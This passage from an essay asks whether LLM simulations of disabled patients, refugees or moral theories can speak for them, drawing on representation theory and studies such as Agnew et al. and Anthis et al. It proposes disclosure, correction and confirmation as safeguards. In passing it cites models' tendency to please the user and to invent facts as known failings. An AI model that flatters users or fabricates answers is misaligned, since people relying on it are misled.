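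A moral parliament could borrow this idea by having people who hold each theory confirm its verdict, though they wouldn't need to check every vote. In the parliament with 40, 35 and 25 votes, the false victory for A depends on the virtue ethicist's verdict, so real virtue ethicists would check that verdict first. If the model had reported the correct result, both the Kantian's and the virtue ethicist's verdicts would need checking, because a mistake about either could overturn the result.

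## Would accurate simulation be enough to speak for a community?

Having real virtue ethicists confirm a decisive vote guards against a mistake by the model. But suppose a hospital simulates all its disabled patients, correctly predicts what each would say, and adopts the policy most of them favour without contacting anyone. The patients get the policy they would have voted for, but many might still feel that the hospital had bypassed them. Political theorists have worked out fairly precisely what they could object to.

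### Resemblance, authorisation and accountability

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin distinguished four views of what makes someone a representative. The first two columns of the table follow the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Representation*.

| View | What makes somebody a representative | What a perfectly accurate simulation provides |
|---|---|---|
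| Formalistic | People authorised them and can hold them to account | Nothing |
| Descriptive | They resemble the people they represent | The same opinions, without the experiences behind them |
| Symbolic | People accept them as standing for the group | Nothing, unless people accept it |
| Substantive | They act in people's interests and respond to their wishes | A good forecast of people's wishes, which may differ from their interests |

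Accuracy is a kind of resemblance, so it mostly supports a claim to speak for a community under the descriptive view of representation. Pitkin thought that this view, taken alone, left "no room for representation as accountability". People can hardly hold representatives to account for whom they resemble, only for what they do.

Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, separates two meanings of accountability. In the first, representatives have to explain their actions, and in the second, the people they represent can punish them, for instance by voting them out. A language model can write an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the model's verdict. The patients can't vote the model out, and they could complain to the hospital only if they knew about the simulation.

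Mansbridge also argues that punishment matters less when people choose a representative who already shares their aims. An accurate simulation might reflect the community's aims, but here the hospital, not the community, chose the model, wrote the prompts and decided what to ask.

A simulation can have a representative's influence even if nobody elected or appointed it. According to the philosopher Wendy Salkin, a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group. An ethics committee treats a simulated nurse this way when it asks the simulation what nurses think and relies on the answer. Salkin describes people who represent a group without knowing it, but when the representative is a simulation, the group may be unaware that it is being represented.

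### What taking part adds

Even if polls predicted elections perfectly, few people would want to cancel the elections. A government can ignore a forecast, but it has to accept the result of an election. Most consultations give people less power than an election does, but they usually give them some.

Real participants can also change the question. In Zohny's ventilator debates, the simulated disability-rights advocate had to choose among four options that didn't include its own proposal. A real campaigner could have refused to vote, or taken the story to a newspaper. A boycott shows organisers that people reject the whole process, but those running a simulation need never face one.

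Discussion changes people's opinions too. A perfect simulator could presumably predict the change, and the decision would then be the same as if the discussion had taken place. But the actual patients would still have their old opinions and wouldn't know why the decision was made.

### The case against replacing participants

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) state the objection most fully in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*. They reviewed 16 proposals to use models in place of people in research and product development, 13 from papers and three from companies. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned sparing people harmful or distressing work.

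Agnew and colleagues consider some of their objections practical, because better models might overcome them. Models invent facts, represent minority opinions poorly and don't keep up when opinions change. Three other objections, they argue, would remain however good the models became:

- Representation requires responding to people's needs and views, and the proposals include no way for people to correct a model that misrepresents them.
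- Inclusion requires sharing power. Participants can withhold data, drop out, or report an unethical study to a regulator, and substitution takes these powers away from them.
- Understanding requires researchers to imagine themselves in a participant's place, which they can't credibly do with a model.

To illustrate the third, Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory and clicks on one of two website designs. The researcher can't tell whether the click expresses a preference.

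The objection about power is the only one of the three that clearly holds even if the simulation is perfectly accurate. If the alien's clicks had matched human choices in thousands of earlier trials, they would be a useful forecast, even if they didn't show why people prefer one design. Developers could update a model every week to keep up with changing opinions, but neither this nor a better track record would give the hospital's patients a way to refuse.

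Agnew and colleagues are open to some kinds of substitution, but they want participants to help set the agenda, supervise their substitutes and have somewhere to take complaints. Some people may be glad to hand over the work of participating, but Agnew and colleagues think researchers should ask them first.

### What people say about being simulated

Researchers have seldom asked the communities themselves. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers who study people through long interviews. These researchers know the communities well, but they were still speaking on others' behalf. Each recreated an interview from one of their own projects, with a model playing the participant. At first, they were surprised by how similar the model's answers were to real participants' stories. After several exchanges, they noticed that the answers lacked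 depth and context. They also worried that simulation would remove participants' consent and erase communities' perspectives.

Ask Amina is a simulated Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, presents it as a way for aid organisations to learn about refugees' needs. It correctly answered 16 of 20 questions from surveys of refugees, but with so few questions, its underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, describes how aid workers, conflict mediators and development experts reacted at a workshop. One participant asked why anybody would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them can tell their own stories. Refugees might well agree with that objection, but the workshop feedback came from professionals.

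The best evidence from people who were themselves represented comes from Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Their 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked the agents better than the single AI. For a given rating, such as satisfaction, the study calculates

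share of the gap recovered = (agents − single AI) / (speaking oneself − single AI).

The agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. That is a good result, but the participants had briefed the agents, which is already a form of authorisation. Nobody in the study had to accept a simulation built from their age and religion without their knowledge. The participants who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents, so a discussion with other people might have widened the gap.

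Another experiment in the study shows that giving everyone an agent doesn't give everyone equal influence. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent brought the final budget closer to its side's preference if its instructions told it to write more or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models. A community could therefore lose an argument because of the model or prompt somebody chose for its agent, even if the agent stated the community's opinions correctly.

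Public attitudes to AI in politics are mixed. In an experiment with 1,850 Germans, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Neither result shows how people would feel about a model that answered in their place.

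### Preparing a consultation

Many uses of simulation don't involve speaking for anybody. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulated people for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They cite a study of 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated at 0.91 with the actual effects after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how effects differed between demographic groups, which matters most for simulating a community.

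Anthis and colleagues say wider use of simulations should depend on progress with five problems: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, answers that resemble people's but are produced differently, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They want researchers to register a simulation's predictions before collecting the human data, ideally alongside experts' forecasts. Even studies simulated in full would need to be partly checked against data from people.

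Anthis and colleagues also reply to Agnew and colleagues that the objections about participation apply to replacing people entirely, which they haven't seen anyone propose in the literature. That may be true of academic papers, but Synthetic Users, one of the products Agnew and colleagues reviewed, advertised user research "without the users". The two sides otherwise disagree less than they seem to, because Anthis and colleagues defend simulation as a way to learn about people, and a correct prediction in a pilot study doesn't take a decision away from anyone.

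*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of preparation. Researchers try out their interview questions on simulated participants based on published studies, then revise the questions before meeting real people. The risk of rehearsal is subtler than that of replacing real participants, because a researcher who drops a question that produced dull simulated answers may never learn that real people cared about it. An easy precaution would be to end each real interview by asking what the researcher has missed.

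### Speaking for people who didn't ask

Defenders of simulation can also point out that surveys and expert advisers represent people who never authorised them. A poll of 1,000 people informs decisions about millions, and a doctor on an ethics committee may describe what patients want without being elected by them. Mansbridge counts some unauthorised representation as legitimate, such as when a legislator advocates for people in other districts.

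This reply shows that requiring everybody's authorisation would be too strict, but not that simulations have the same standing as surveys and advisers. People who answer a poll have agreed to take part, and they give their own answers. An adviser who misrepresents patients can lose their reputation, and the committee can ask how they know what patients want. The organisation behind a simulation can face similar pressure if it puts its name to the result. If it doesn't, the simulation has less claim to be heard than a poll or an adviser, and no claim to a vote.

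Some people can't take part in surveys or hearings. Albrecht argues that simulated answers may be better than no data where surveys are impossible. His example is the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, when interviews were dangerous and too slow. Salkin likewise allows outsiders to speak informally for a group in some cases, including when its members would face serious harm by identifying themselves. A gay man in a country that imprisons gay people might prefer a simulation to a public hearing.

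Future people are a harder case because they have no opinions yet for a simulation to match, so the assumption of perfect accuracy makes no sense. One can still argue about their interests, such as a habitable climate, but a human guardian can do that too, and a parliament can dismiss a guardian who does it badly. Refugees, by contrast, have opinions and can state them. A war or an epidemic may justify acting before anyone can reach them, but it doesn't justify treating them as permanently absent.

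Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about models as moral advisers. Because a model has no class, race or nationality of its own but has learned from many kinds of people, it might be impartial in a way that no single person can be. Yet Neuman expects people to keep making their collective decisions themselves, with such models advising them, and warns that a model's single moderate answer can hide real disagreement.

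### Theories have no members

These objections hardly apply to a simulated Kantian. Kantianism has no members whose consent is needed, and it can't be harmed if a committee ignores it. The simulation needs only to be accurate, judged by Kantian texts and principles.

Political theorists have described this kind of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer's proposal that some international bodies represent discourses, meaning shared ways of thinking about an issue, because they could never include everyone they affect. Edmund Burke had earlier held that politicians represent interests. Pitkin explains that Burke regarded these interests as objective and separate from any particular person. She was wary of applying this view to people, but it suits an ethical theory quite well.

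Adherents can still complain that a simulation misdescribes their theory. A modern Kantian who thinks it right to lie to the murderer at the door has reason to object if a committee records "the Kantian view" as forbidding the lie. The remedy is to correct the description or specify which Kantian view it describes, but the error doesn't give Kantians a right to approve the committee's decision.

The distinction is less clear when a theory's influence depends on its popularity. If a moral parliament gives virtue ethics 30% of the votes because 30% of the public accept it, the votes in a sense belong to those people, and they can reasonably ask who is casting them. Catholicism is also a mixed case, because Church officials have the authority to say what the Church teaches but no comparable authority to say what Catholics think.

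### Disclosure, correction and confirmation

Three safeguards would meet most of the critics' concerns and still leave simulations useful. The first is disclosure. Anyone who uses a simulated verdict should label it as simulated, name the model, publish the prompt and report how well earlier simulations of the group matched real answers. Albrecht would also let users ask which sources an answer drew on and how the system used them to reach it. Disclosure gives the hospital's patients somebody to complain to, but it doesn't by itself give them any power.

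The second is a right of correction. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina, with the authority to approve or change it, and adds that communities would need training and resources to do this properly. It also matters which members do the correcting. The philosopher Iris Marion Young warned that a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones, and an organisation's leaders could likewise shape a persona to represent some members at the expense of others. Where members disagree, the persona's published description should record the disagreement.

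Correction can even make a simulation less accurate. A community organisation might remove an opinion that many members hold but the organisation finds embarrassing, such as tolerance of wife-beating. A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence needs the uncorrected estimate, while a committee that wants to hear the community's case needs the version community members endorse. Keeping both versions, with different labels, would be sensible.

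The third safeguard is human confirmation. Before a decision takes effect, members of the group, or people they have chosen, should be able to approve it, reject it or propose an option missing from the simulation. Silence shouldn't count as approval. Only decisions that affect the group would need confirmation, so researchers could still use simulations freely for drafts and pilot studies. In an emergency, an aid organisation could act on a simulated answer immediately, but the decision would lapse unless the refugees confirmed it when somebody could reach them.
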